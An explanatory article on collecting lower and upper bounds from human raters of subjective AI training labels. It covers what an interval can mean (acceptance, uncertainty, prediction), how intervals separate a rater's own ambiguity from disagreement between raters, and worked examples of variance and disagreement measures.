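# Interval ratings for subjective labels: asking raters for a lower and an upper bound, and what this keeps of their disagreement

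## Why one score per item is a thin record of a subjective judgement

Interval rating is a way of collecting human judgements for AI training data. Raters mark a lower and an upper bound on a scale, say 2 to 5 on a seven-point toxicity scale, instead of the usual single number. It is mainly used for subjective labels, on which attentive people who understand the task can still disagree. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, contrasts asking whether an image contains a bird, where people mostly agree, with asking whether a comment is toxic, where they often do not. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) lists sentiment, hate speech, humour, sarcasm, irony and emotion among the other standard cases. It also reports low agreement between raters after correcting for chance, at 27% on a well-known emotion dataset and 46% on a hate-speech one.

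Raters, whom much of the literature calls "annotators", supply the labels. They may be crowdworkers who earn a small sum per item on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, or students, specialists or volunteers. The number of raters per item varies widely. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) described a standard practice in which more than 90 percent of the examples had only one rater. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how alike the answers of different language models are, used 25 human labels per item.

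### From scores to training targets

Most training methods need one target per item, however many people rated it. Developers of classifiers, which are programs that sort texts into classes such as toxic and non-toxic, usually use the majority vote. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) write the standard training loss as −log *p*(*y*|*x*), where *x* is the text, *y* the majority label and *p* the probability the model gives to that label. The loss falls to zero only when the model puts all its probability on *y*, whether all five raters chose *y* or only three did. Lu and colleagues argue that models trained this way become overconfident on the items that divide people.

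A reward model predicts how much people would approve of an answer, and developers then train a chatbot to give answers with high predicted approval. The ratings used to train the reward model usually compare two answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that raters are most often asked which answer is better and by how much, on a scale of five or eight points, but that developers often reduce the reply to a binary signal before training. A slight preference then counts the same as a strong one. Some projects drop contested items altogether. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, removed 15% of its samples because the raters reached no consensus on the better output.

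Automated judges are language models that grade text in place of human raters, and researchers check them against human labels, which they have often already merged. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models with three human coders individually and with the label that at least two of the three had chosen. The models generally agreed more with the majority label. That is weak evidence of accuracy, since the vote may have overridden a defensible minority reading. In *Artificial Hivemind*, the correlation between human ratings and the scores of reward models and automated judges dropped substantially on items where the 25 raters disagreed most. The researchers suspected that these models had learned mainly from examples on which people agree. This is plausible, but an average over divided raters is also less reliable, which could also lower the correlation,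 and the drop alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

### What the average leaves out

Suppose five people rate two comments for toxicity on a seven-point scale. One comment gets 1, 1, 4, 7, 7 and the other gets 4, 4, 4, 4, 4. Both have a mean and median of 4, and if 5 or more counts as toxic, the majority finds neither comment toxic. But the standard deviation is 3 for the first set of scores and 0 for the second. A model that learns from the averages gets the same target for both comments, even though two people find the first harmless and two find it as toxic as the scale allows, while everyone places the second in the middle.

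Giving the model all five scores does not by itself help. If *f* is the model's prediction, *y*ᵢ the score of rater *i* and *ȳ* the average, then the squared error that training commonly minimises splits into two parts:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}(f-y_i)^2 = 5(f-\bar{y})^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{5}(y_i-\bar{y})^2$$

The second part does not depend on *f*, so the best prediction is still 4 for both comments. To preserve the spread, the dataset must record it and the training target must represent it.

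Real items look like this too. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a dataset of paired questions. Four raters judged how closely "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" paraphrase each other, on a scale from −5 to 5. They answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. The average is 1.25, a weak yes, but no rater gave a score within two points of it.

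A single score doesn't record how certain the rater was, and this information is lost even before scores are averaged. Of the five raters who gave the comment a 4, one may have been sure that it belongs in the middle, while another may have thought anything from 2 to 6 defensible and picked 4 because the form accepted only one number. Chen, Weld and Zhang (2021), in *Goldilocks*, make this point about rating scales in general. Raters have to give an ambiguous item a precise placement, so the scores mix each rater's own uncertainty with differences between raters. Publishing every individual score instead of the average does not recover that uncertainty.

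### Mistakes, unclear items and different standards

Why do scores for the same item spread at all? Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, name simple mistakes, ambiguous items and divergent interpretations. They borrow a model from survey research and psychological testing, in which the label that rater *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* is a sum:

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

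Here μ is the item's true label, β the error due to the item's difficulty, ρ the rater's stable tendency and σ the noise on that occasion. A looser version of the model, for subjective tasks, allows the true label to differ from person to person.

Fatigue, distraction and slips of attention cause mistakes, which make a rater inconsistent with himself. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured such inconsistency on a small scale. Ten participants compared the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Carelessness shouldn't be blamed for all of the other third, because people with no settled preference will waver when forced to choose. Consistency was so low among the pairs where people had called one answer "slightly better" that the paper tested its models only on the "much better"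 pairs.

An unclear item can be read in more than one way. Chew and colleagues give the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where either the bird or the cage could be what talks. More careful raters would not remove this ambiguity, and the same rater may see both readings.

Raters can also disagree because their standards or values differ, and here each may be quite certain of their own score. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, describes a study of Twitter posts from vulnerable communities in Chicago, in which community members flagged more posts as aggressive than student raters did. It also cites an experiment in which changing the make-up of a simulated jury of raters altered 14% of toxicity verdicts. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell and colleagues, 2021) describes a measure of polarisation for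 the extreme case, where each of two groups agrees strongly within itself but they choose different labels.

The scores 1, 1, 4, 7, 7 could come from two groups with opposed standards, from five people who all saw that a remark could be either friendly teasing or contempt and resolved the doubt in different ways, or from a couple of raters who misread the scale. With one score per rater per item, we can't distinguish these cases from that item's scores alone. Repeated ratings would help to expose mistakes, but would double the work. A small spread doesn't always mean real agreement, either. Munir and colleagues collect reports of crowdworkers who guess what the client wants to hear because they can lose their pay for a deviating answer.

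### From noise to information

For a long time researchers treated disagreement among raters as noise. The classic method, from Dawid and Skene (1979), estimates the true labels and the reliability of the raters together. It starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates how often each rater gives each answer when a given label is the true one. It then uses those error rates to recompute the probable true labels, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. Later versions also accounted for the difficulty of each item. The method works well where one answer is right and some raters are sloppy. But it assumes one true label per item, so it treats a rater's consistently different standard of offensiveness as a consistent error.

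In 2015, Aroyo and Welty listed seven "myths" of human labelling, among them that every example has one correct interpretation, that disagreement is bad and that more detailed guidelines help. As evidence, they used sentences in which raters had to name the relation between two marked terms. Raters were unanimous about a sentence that calls antibiotics the first treatment for typhus. They split over one that says people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were scarce, which at most implies that antibiotics treat the disease. Raters disagreed more when a sentence expressed a relation less clearly, and a single label would have lost this information. Aroyo and Welty found that stricter guidelines raised agreement, but by making raters choose answers they might not believe. They also found that the pattern of answers stabilized at about 15 raters per sentence, far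 more than most projects pay for.

In 2022, Plank named the differences between raters' labels "human label variation". She preferred "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the views can't all be right, and she excluded errors, such as slips of attention, from the term. She reported that aggregating the labels was still the most common remedy. Discarding items with low agreement instead wastes data and can make models worse.

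Four years later, researchers have largely accepted the argument. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) calls it "now established" that disagreement in subjective tasks is signal. The field has a workshop series, NLPerspectives, and a competition, Learning With Disagreements, which ran in 2021, 2023 and 2025. The introduction to *The 4th Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP* (2025) describes a shift from the single "ground truth" label towards tasks where several points of view may be equally valid. The fifth workshop followed in May 2026.

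Leonardelli and colleagues report that 15 teams entered the 2025 competition. The teams' systems had to predict how the raters' answers spread over the options (a soft label), what each rater had said, or both. On the paraphrase data, the best system's predicted spread was off by about one scale point on average, compared with 3.2 points for a baseline that always gave the most common answer pattern. The three leading systems all predicted each rater's answers and built the spread from those predictions. Disagreement is therefore regular enough to learn, at least for raters the system has seen before. Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test whether a system could predict a new rater's answers.

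Ordinary practice has changed less. Munir and colleagues, whose review covers 2020 to 2025, still describe majority voting as standard. They also see a shift from people writing labels to people checking labels proposed by a model, and people tend to confirm a plausible suggestion. Even in the competition's data, only one of the four datasets, on logical inference, let a rater choose several labels at once. Two others use numeric scales, for sarcasm and for paraphrase, and in both each rater gives one number per item.

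### The interval answer

An interval gives raters that freedom on a scale. Suppose the five people who scored a comment 1, 1, 4, 7 and 7 had marked bounds instead. They might have answered 1–2, 1–2, 3–5, 6–7 and 6–7, so that the low and high scorers had no value in common. Or they might have answered 1–5, 1–5, 2–6, 3–7 and 3–7. Then all five accept anything from 3 to 5, and the spread in their single scores came from which value in their interval each person happened to report.

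Survey researchers had already experimented with questionnaires that let people mark a stretch of a line instead of a point when the idea appeared in AI data work. *A Case for a Range of Acceptable Annotations*, a 2018 paper by three Google researchers, Palomaki, Rhinehart and Tseng, was an early statement of it there. They accepted that many labelling tasks are subjective, but they did not trust the crowd as fully as Aroyo and Welty did. They argued that some items have only one acceptable answer and that some answers are simply bad. They used the term "acceptable variation" for the range of labels for an item that meet the task's standard of quality.

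The number of raters who choose an answer does not determine whether it falls inside that range. In one example from Palomaki and colleagues, 15 crowdworkers labelled the relation between fungi and fungal infections in a sentence saying that fungi may cause the infections. Thirteen chose "causes" and one chose "associated with". "Associated with" is acceptable, since whatever causes a thing is also associated with it, but a majority vote would discard it. In a harder sentence about riboflavin and riboflavin deficiency, "prevents" and "manifestation" got one vote each. Palomaki and colleagues accept "prevents", because an adequate intake prevents the deficiency, and reject "manifestation". They warn that a project which scores its workers against a single expert answer may punish the people who supply the most useful information. They suggest mixing in some objective questions with predictable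 answers as a fairer check, because a worker who is consistent on those probably has a reason for giving an unusual answer elsewhere.

Their range is an unordered set of labels, and they left rating scales to later work. The range also belongs to the item and the task, so someone other than the rater has to decide which labels qualify. Three years later, *Goldilocks* asked each crowdworker for a lower and an upper bound on a continuous scale, so each range is one person's own answer.

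## What an interval answer can mean

When raters set the bounds themselves, the meaning of the bounds depends on the question the raters think they are answering. Suppose a rater places a comment "between 3 and 5" on a seven-point toxicity scale. She could mean any of these things:

- *Acceptance*: every value from 3 to 5 is an acceptable score for the comment, and every value outside is not.
- *Uncertainty*: exactly one score is right, and the rater does not know which, but believes that it lies between 3 and 5. This is incomplete without a degree of confidence, because someone who wants to be 99% sure of including the right score needs a wider interval than someone content with 50%.
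- *Comparison*: the scale carries comments that already have a rating. The rater is confident that the ones below 3 are milder than the new comment and that the ones above 5 are worse, but cannot tell it apart from those in between.
- *Variation*: the quantity itself changes from one occasion to the next, from 3 at its lowest to 5 at its highest.
- *Prediction*: other people would give the comment different scores, and the rater expects those scores to run from 3 to 5. Here one has to say what share of the scores the interval should cover, since a single eccentric could stretch it to the ends of the scale.

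### Conjunctive and disjunctive sets

The difference between acceptance and uncertainty is an instance of a more general distinction between two kinds of set. Couso and Dubois (2014), in *Statistical reasoning with set-valued information*, call a set conjunctive, or ontic, when its elements together make up the thing it describes, as {English, French} does for the languages spoken by someone who speaks both. A disjunctive, or epistemic, set describes what someone knows about a single value. It lists candidates, only one of which can be right, such as the range of dates given by someone who knows only roughly when a president was born. In symbols, a conjunctive set *C* is the value of a variable, *X* = *C*, while a disjunctive set *E* only narrows down a value, *x* ∈ *E*.

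If a rater answers "between 3 and 5" to express acceptance, the interval is conjunctive, meaning that 3, 4 and 5 are all fine. If the rater is expressing uncertainty, the interval is disjunctive, because only one score in that range is right and the rater doesn't know which. On a continuous scale, that score may also fall between the whole numbers.

*Capturing Richer Information* (Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell, 2020), a study of interval answers in surveys, illustrates the two meanings with dice. The numbers on the faces of a die run from 1 to 6, and that range is a complete and certain answer. The sum of two dice lies between 2 and 12, but only one sum will be correct, whether the dice are still unrolled or already rolled and hidden. Uncovering the hidden dice shrinks this interval to a single number, whereas no further information would shrink the range from 1 to 6.

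The distinction between uncertainty and acceptance matters most when two intervals do not overlap. If one rater answers 1–2 and another answers 6–7, and both are expressing uncertainty about the right score, at least one of them has missed it. But if each is giving the range of scores they would accept, both may have reported their own standards accurately. An analyst who reads these acceptable ranges as uncertainty will therefore mistake differences of opinion for errors.

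The choice also affects what one can calculate. Suppose a rater gives four comments the intervals 1–2, 3–5, 4–6 and 6–7, and a score of 5 or more counts as toxic. Under acceptance, the rater would accept a toxic score for exactly three of the four. Under uncertainty, the share of comments whose right score is 5 or more has only a lower and an upper limit. Couso and Dubois take the formulas from the statistician Dempster:

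$$\underline{P}(A)=\sum_{E\subseteq A}p(E)\qquad\qquad \overline{P}(A)=\sum_{E\cap A\neq\emptyset}p(E)$$

Here *A* is the set of toxic scores, and *p*(*E*) is the share of comments with the interval *E*. The lower limit is one quarter, the share of comments whose interval lies entirely within *A* (in this case, only 6–7). The upper limit is three quarters, the share whose interval includes at least one score in *A*.

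Measures of spread also depend on how the intervals are read. Suppose the rater gives five comments the same interval, 3–5. If the intervals are conjunctive sets, the five answers are identical and their variance is zero. If they are disjunctive sets, each contains one exact but unknown score. The five scores might all be 4, with a variance of zero, or they might be two 3s and three 5s, with a variance of 0.96. Couso and Dubois add a further possibility, corresponding to variation, that the quantity may itself be random, like the daily rainfall at one place. Then even a single comment's score has a variance, whereas a fixed but unknown score has none. For the interval 3–5, this variance could be as high as 1, if the score were 3 half the time and 5 the other half.

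Some analyses don't depend on which view is chosen. The average lower bound and the average upper bound are the same on either view. Schollmeyer (2019), in *A Short Note on the Equivalence of the Ontic and the Epistemic*, shows that the two views also give the same results for stochastic dominance, a way of testing whether one group's values are generally higher than another's. Researchers who only average bounds can therefore postpone the choice until they have to explain what the averaged interval stands for.

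The other readings fit the scheme less well. If the interval describes variation, it is a conjunctive set when the rater knows the quantity well, as with the lowest and highest temperature of a day. If it is a prediction of other people's answers, the spread of those answers is a real range, but the rater is guessing at it. If it comes from comparison, it marks the limit of what the rater can tell apart and doesn't show whether the comment has an exact position on the scale.

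In *Goldilocks*, Chen and colleagues use "epistemic" for disagreement between raters about where an item belongs, and "aleatoric" for ambiguity inherent in the item. Couso and Dubois use "epistemic" differently, for a set that represents one person's incomplete knowledge, whether or not anyone else disagrees.

### Four hard cases

A rater reads the reply "Brilliant idea, as always" in an online discussion and cannot tell whether it is sincere or sarcastic. She would score it 1 for toxicity if it is sincere and 6 if it is sarcastic. "1 or 6" would record her view best, but the form only accepts an interval, so she marks 1–6. That interval includes 3 and 4, which she thinks are wrong on either reading.

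Which reading comes closest depends on what "toxic" means in the task. If it means that the author intended to offend, the interval is closest to a statement of uncertainty, because the author had some intention that the rater doesn't know. More context could resolve that uncertainty. In *Judgment Sieve*, a later study that also collects ranges, Chen and Zhang (2023) treat missing context as a main source of ambiguity and point out that the post a comment replies to can reverse the verdict. Adding raters helps less. In *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017), another 15 to 20 labels produced a reliable verdict for many of the initially unclear utterances, but some stayed ambiguous even with 30.

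If "toxic" instead means that the comment would drive readers away, there may be no single correct answer, because some readers would leave and others would laugh. Chen and colleagues describe the toxicity task in *Goldilocks* as estimating how strongly the commenter meant to offend, but the definition they showed raters was about comments "likely to make you leave a discussion". One careful rater could therefore judge the commenter's intent while another judged the comment's effect on readers.

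It would be a serious mistake here to read 1–6 as meaning that the rater would accept any score in that range. Under that reading, 3.5 would be a good score, and a model that learned to give it would rate the reply as mildly toxic, when the reply is either harmless or nasty.

**The age of a person in a photo.** Age is the clearest case of uncertainty because the person had one age when the photo was taken. *Goldilocks* used portraits with that age on record. If a rater answers 25–35 and the person was 38, the interval is wrong, even if it looked reasonable. A researcher can count how often the intervals contain the true age, and training methods that assume one true value inside each interval make sense here.

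If an interval were the range of ratings a rater would accept, there would be nothing to check. A rater who said 20–25 and one who said 30–35 would have different standards, and predictions of 25 and 35 would be equally good for a rater who answered 25–35. Even under the correct reading, the midpoint calls for some caution, because it may not be the person's best estimate. Ellerby and colleagues use it to locate an interval but do not assume that it is. Someone who thinks 17 most likely but can't rule out 25 might answer 16–25, which has a midpoint of 20.5.

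Rewording the question slightly would change what the interval means. "How old does this person look?" has no answer in a birth register, so an interval might be the range of ages the rater finds fitting, or the rater's prediction of what other people would say.

*The Interval Consensus Model* (Kloft, Siepe and Heck, 2025) gives 60 to 80 percent as a possible answer when a rater is asked what probability "often" means. The acceptance reading fits here, because "often" doesn't mean one exact percentage. English speakers can correctly use it for something that happens 62% of the time or 78% of the time. Couso and Dubois treat "tall" the same way, as the set of all heights compatible with the word.

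A rater may give a wide interval for "often" because they know how loosely people use the word. Someone who read the interval as uncertainty would mistake this knowledge for ignorance. They would conclude that "often" means one number, perhaps 70%, and that better-informed raters would give narrower answers.

The same numbers can express uncertainty in a different task. If a friend says that a train is often late and a listener has to estimate how often, there is one true frequency, and 60–80 percent describes what the listener knows about it. Kloft and colleagues note that the same response format can serve both purposes. They take an interval to show the respondent's uncertainty around a best guess when the target is a single value, and a judgement about which values are plausible when the target is a range. Which of the two applies depends on the subject matter, so nobody can tell from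 the numbers alone.

Suppose a person rates how well "I am well organised" describes her and answers 2–6 out of 7. She may know very well that she is meticulous at work and chaotic at home, in which case the interval can describe variation in her behaviour. In *Measuring the variability of personality traits with interval responses*, Kloft, Snijder and Heck (2024) explicitly ask respondents to look back and mark how much their own behaviour varies. They hope this can replace the laborious method of questioning people repeatedly in their daily lives.

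Replacing the interval with its midpoint would describe her as moderately organised, which she may never be. If the interval expressed uncertainty instead, the same answer would suggest that she doesn't know how organised she is and could narrow the interval by thinking harder. If it expressed the range of ratings she finds acceptable, the vagueness would be in the word "organised" rather than in her behaviour.

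Whether the widths measure variation is less clear. Kloft and colleagues (2025) report that the widths for extraversion and for conscientiousness did not behave like measures of two different things. Part of the width may therefore come from a general habit, such as always setting the slider's two handles far apart.

### How instructions decide the reading

The same form can collect all of these answers. *Discriminant validity of interval response formats* (Kloft and Heck, 2024) describes one slider with two handles that can capture variability in self-ratings, uncertainty in forecasts and ambiguity in the use of words. Raters get some guidance from the subject, since most people know that a person in a photo has only one age. But an interval for toxicity, helpfulness or similarity could mean several things, so the wording of the task has to specify which one is intended.

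In *Goldilocks*, raters compare each new item with examples on the scale. They work up from the bottom until they can no longer say with confidence that the nearest example belongs below the new item, then work down from the top in the same way. Chen and colleagues define the result as the range in which the rater can't confidently distinguish items. But they also describe it more loosely as the part of the scale where the item "could be placed", which sounds more like acceptance or uncertainty.

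Two of the three researchers, Chen and Zhang, used the method again in *Judgment Sieve*, which describes a range as the values that a rater finds acceptable. The task had hardly changed. The raters who judged the similarity of word pairs still had to move the slider until the pair on one side was "definitely more similar" than the pair in question. The paper therefore interprets comparisons between pairs as judgments about which values are acceptable.

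Intervals based on comparison with examples and intervals of acceptable scores will often roughly coincide, because someone who can't rank a comment against the examples at 3 and 5 will probably accept both scores for it. But a rater may see at once that one insult is slightly worse than another and still accept a 4 or a 5 for either. She would then give narrow intervals when comparing and wide ones when choosing acceptable scores. The opposite can happen when the scale has few examples. A rater with one exact score in mind may still leave a wide interval, because no example is close enough to narrow it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the precision of their ranges depends mainly on the number of examples, and that ambiguous examples set a minimum width. Adding examples could therefore narrow the intervals without changing which scores raters find acceptable.

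In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang argue that agreement between two raters need not be mutual. If one answers 4–5 and the other 2–6, the second accepts every value the first accepts, but the first rejects some values the second accepts. This follows if an interval shows which values a rater accepts. If it comes from comparing examples, the first rater has not rejected anything and may be better at telling the examples apart.

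Ellerby and colleagues asked respondents to draw an ellipse around part of a line, and deliberately let a wider ellipse express uncertainty, range or vagueness. The instructions told respondents to circle the entire scale if they did not know the answer, but also to include every value that was a correct response. Someone who had no idea and someone who considered every value correct would therefore draw the same ellipse. This did not harm the study, which only tested whether widths varied with known differences between questions, but a team training a model on such answers could not tell these two cases apart.

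Their results also suggest that the readings differ in practice. Using the same tool, respondents were overconfident and gave intervals that were too narrow when an interval stood for missing knowledge, but they were well calibrated when it stood for a real range.

A project can avoid much of the confusion by asking a more specific question. The question can be about acceptance ("Which scores would you accept as correct?"), uncertainty ("Between which two scores are you 90% sure that the right one lies?") or prediction ("Between which two scores would nine out of ten other people's answers fall?"). A dataset of intervals should include the exact instructions, so that later users can look up what raters were supposed to report, even if some raters may have misunderstood.

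### When one interval contains other people's disagreement

A single interval contains disagreement between raters only if it is read as a prediction of how other raters will answer. On any other reading, disagreement appears only when several raters' intervals are compared.

Suppose a rater is certain that a joke deserves a 2 but knows that many people would find it offensive. Her acceptance interval is 2–2, and her prediction interval might be 2–6. Another rater can't decide between 2 and 6 but expects everyone else to be equally torn and settle on a 4. His acceptance interval could be 2–6, while his prediction interval is 4–4. If public opinion about such jokes changed without either rater hearing of it, their predictions could become wrong, but their acceptance intervals would be as accurate as before because they describe only the raters' own standards.

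Two of the other readings, uncertainty and variation, also seem to cover disagreement between people. A rater might take "the right score" to mean the average of everyone's scores and give an uncertainty interval for it. But being unsure whether the average is 3 or 5 is different from expecting people's answers to range from 3 to 5. A rater can be quite sure that the average is 4 and also sure that half the public would say 1 and the other half 7. Variation would include disagreement if the "occasions" were different readers of the same comment, but that is the same as the prediction reading.

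Chen and Zhang make the same distinction, saying that ambiguity comes from each rater's own answer, while disagreement emerges only when several raters' answers are combined. The data in *Goldilocks* are consistent with this. Chen and colleagues compared the average width of the ranges for each item with the spread of single scores that other raters had given it. For toxicity, and for how filling a pictured meal looked, the widths explained less than 1% of the variation in spread (*R*² < 0.01). Each average came from only five raters, and the resulting noise would weaken any correlation. Even so, the result does not support the idea that a wide interval from one person indicates that people disagree about the item.

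Chen and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Chung and others in which raters go beyond their own position and spread weights over several neighbouring labels, to help estimate a crowd's collective answer. They object that raters have little guidance on how to divide the weight. Predictions of other people's answers have another weakness as a record of disagreement, because a rater can misjudge others, especially those whose standards she does not know. If an interval instead records the labels a rater would accept, the people who hold those standards report them directly, but the dataset has to include those people among its raters and keep their intervals separate.

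## Ambiguity within a rater and disagreement between raters

The case for intervals depends on keeping two things apart that a single score runs together: a rater's own doubt, and the differences between one rater and the next. Chen (2023), in *Understanding and Addressing Uncertainty of the Crowd*, a dissertation that includes both range-rating studies, states the premises most plainly. If an interval means the values a rater accepts, the argument runs as follows:

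1. Raters often accept more than one value for an item.
2. A form with room for one number makes them pick one of those values, partly arbitrarily.
3. The spread of single scores therefore mixes ambiguity with disagreement.
4. Intervals show whether the values that different raters accept overlap or are disjoint.

The conclusion is that intervals preserve disagreement that single scores obscure. Each step of the argument could be wrong independently of the others, and some steps have better evidence than others.

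### From several acceptable values to one spread

Chen gives two examples of raters who can't settle on one answer. One can't tell whether a dark photo shows a person. The other has to rate a mediocre restaurant from one to five stars and has no strong opinion. The scale is finer than the reviewer's opinion, even though nothing about the restaurant is unclear. Ambiguity therefore depends partly on the scale, and someone who gives exactly three stars out of five might accept anything from 50 to 65 out of 100.

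Raters probably don't usually have one exact value in mind. If they always did, their intervals would shrink to points and the extra work would gain nothing. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes rating tasks with several correct answers as very common. But a question can be subjective without being ambiguous. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) allows for subjective tasks in which each person has one definite answer.

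The word "partly" is needed in the second premise because, if all raters reported the midpoint of the values they accept, their scores would still show where their intervals lie, and only the widths would be lost. Scores are a less reliable guide to the intervals when raters choose at random among the values they accept, or follow different private rules. For example, two raters may accept the same values, but a cautious one may report the worst score she finds defensible and a lenient one the mildest. Guerdan and colleagues include this effect of forced choice in their statistical model of ratings, along with real differences of interpretation and lapses of attention.

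An experiment in *Goldilocks* measured how much one person's score for the same item changes within a session. Each worker gave single scores to a sequence of 20 items, in which the tenth and twentieth repeated the first. For toxicity, the second score for the repeated comment differed from the first by an average of 0.105 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average difference was 0.133 in another group, whose members also saw their own earlier ratings of other items as anchors. On a seven-point scale, these differences would be about 0.6 and 0.8 points.

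This fits the idea of a partly arbitrary choice but doesn't prove it. The shift between the second and third scores was smaller, at 0.062 and 0.090, so some of the first shift probably came from getting used to the scale. The workers also gave no intervals, so nobody knows whether both of a worker's scores lay within the range he would have accepted.

How much of the spread could come from such choices? Suppose that each rater picks a score uniformly at random from their own interval. If *Y* is the score of a randomly chosen rater, *M* the midpoint of that rater's interval and *W* its width, then

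$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\operatorname{Var}(M)+\frac{E[W^2]}{12}$$

The variance of the midpoints reflects disagreement about location. The other term depends only on the widths, so it reflects ambiguity. The two sets of intervals that could lie behind the scores 1, 1, 4, 7 and 7 illustrate the difference, assuming a large crowd in which each of the five intervals in a set is equally common. With 1–2, 1–2, 3–5, 6–7 and 6–7, the midpoints contribute 5 to the variance and the widths 0.13, so nearly all of the spread is disagreement. With 1–5, 1–5, 2–6, 3–7 and 3–7, the midpoints contribute 0.8 and the widths 1.33, so more than 60% of the spread comes from arbitrary choices within the intervals.

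An analyst with single scores sees only the total variances, 5.13 and 2.13. The smaller one could just as well come from raters who are all certain and differ moderately, so moderate spreads are hard to interpret. A very large spread like 5.13 does show disagreement under this model, because a uniform choice from the whole seven-point scale has a variance of only 3. But the model may overstate what can be learned from single scores. Someone who can't tell whether a remark is sincere or sarcastic might answer 1 or 6 and never anything between, which produces far more spread than a uniform choice.

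In the measurement model of Chew and colleagues, a rater's choice that changes from one occasion to the next would count as noise, like a slip of attention. By giving an interval, a rater can report the ambiguity directly, in one sitting.

This mixture causes practical problems. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) cites a finding by Kapania and others that practitioners could not tell minority opinions from noise. A team that removes outlying scores to clean its data may therefore discard well-informed minority views along with the noise.

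### What the bounds reveal, and what has to happen next

Two single scores either match or differ. Chen points out that ranges can also partly agree. For example, ranges of 2–4 and 3–6 share the values from 3 to 4, even if the two raters' single scores would have been 2 and 6.

Chen and colleagues tested whether ranges describe the relations between items better than single scores do. Separate workers compared items in pairs and said which was more toxic, or which meal was more filling, or that they could not tell. The researchers then tried to reconstruct the distribution of these answers for each pair in three ways. With ranges, they counted overlaps as "can't tell". With single scores, they checked which score was higher. In the third method, they treated all the spread in the single scores as ambiguity by drawing a 95% confidence interval around each item's average and counting two items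 as indistinguishable if their intervals overlapped.

They measured the error by how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn the reconstructed distribution into the real one. For toxicity, the error was 0.332 with ranges, 0.367 with single scores and 0.451 with confidence intervals. For the meals, it was 0.424, 0.449 and 0.597. Of the pairs that people could tell apart, confidence intervals wrongly merged 43.5% for toxicity and 68.1% for meals, while ranges wrongly merged 22.1% and 30.9%.

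These results support the claim that spread between raters is a poor proxy for ambiguity. They are weaker evidence against single scores, because ranges beat a plain comparison of scores by less than a tenth. The confidence intervals were also a weak baseline, because the width of a confidence interval around an average depends on both the item and the number of raters, narrowing as more people rate the item.

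Even if all four premises hold, they establish only that intervals can reveal disagreement when someone collects them. To preserve it, the widths also have to be meaningful, because raters who habitually set the handles far apart would produce overlapping intervals even when they disagree. The dataset has to store each rater's bounds separately, and anyone who combines the intervals or trains a model on them must also keep the raters distinct. Simply averaging the bounds can hide the disagreement. The two opposed camps with 1–2, 1–2, 3–5, 6–7 and 6–7 have an average interval of 3.4 to 4.6, while the five raters who all accept 3 to 5 have one of 2 to 6. The item that splits the raters therefore gets the narrower interval and looks like the clearer of the two.

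### Two measures for two kinds of uncertainty

Chen and Zhang turned the distinction into two numbers per item. Let rater *i* give the interval from *l*ᵢ to *u*ᵢ on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *n* be the number of raters. The ambiguity score is the mean width:

$$M_a=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i-l_i)$$

The disagreement score starts from overlap. For each pair of raters, Chen and Zhang take the share of rater *i*'s interval that rater *j*'s interval covers. Wide intervals overlap more often by accident, so they subtract the overlap they would expect by chance, which they set equal to the width of *j*'s interval. They add up the results over all of *i*'s peers, average over the raters and reverse the sign, so that a higher score means more disagreement:

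$$M_d=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\neq i}\left[\frac{|I_i\cap I_j|}{u_i-l_i}-(u_j-l_j)\right]$$

Here |*I*ᵢ ∩ *I*ⱼ| is the length of the overlap between the two intervals. A positive score means less overlap than expected by chance, and a negative score means more.

Suppose three raters, A, B and C, answer [0.2, 0.5], [0.4, 0.7] and [0.8, 0.9]. The widths are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, so the mean width, *M*ₐ, is 0.7/3, or 0.233. A's and B's intervals overlap from 0.4 to 0.5, a third of each, and C's interval overlaps neither.

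- For A, the comparison with B gives 0.333 − 0.3 and the comparison with C gives 0 − 0.1, which add up to −0.067.
- For B, the numbers are the same, again −0.067.
- For C, both comparisons give 0 − 0.3, which add up to −0.6.

The average of the three is −0.244, so *M*_d is 0.244. The raters overlap less than expected by chance, mostly because of C.

### Testing the disagreement measure

The formula divides by the rater's own width, so it is undefined for a rater who marks a single point. *Goldilocks* allows such answers and treats placing one handle on top of the other as complete certainty. This could be fixed by counting a point as fully covered if it lies inside the other interval and as uncovered if it lies outside. A more serious problem is that *M*_d can be much lower for two nearly certain raters at opposite ends of the scale than for two hesitant neighbours. Raters with [0, 0.02]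 and [0.98, 1] have zero overlap and an expected overlap of 0.02, so their *M*_d is only 0.02, while raters with [0.1, 0.5] and [0.5, 0.9] get 0.4.

Collecting the terms of the formula shows why:

$$M_d=(n-1)\,(M_a-\bar{O})$$

where *Ō* is the overlap ratio averaged over all ordered pairs of raters. If no two intervals overlap, *Ō* is zero and *M*_d is just a multiple of *M*ₐ. In exactly the case where raters have nothing in common, the disagreement score contains no information beyond the ambiguity score. It also ignores how far apart the intervals lie.

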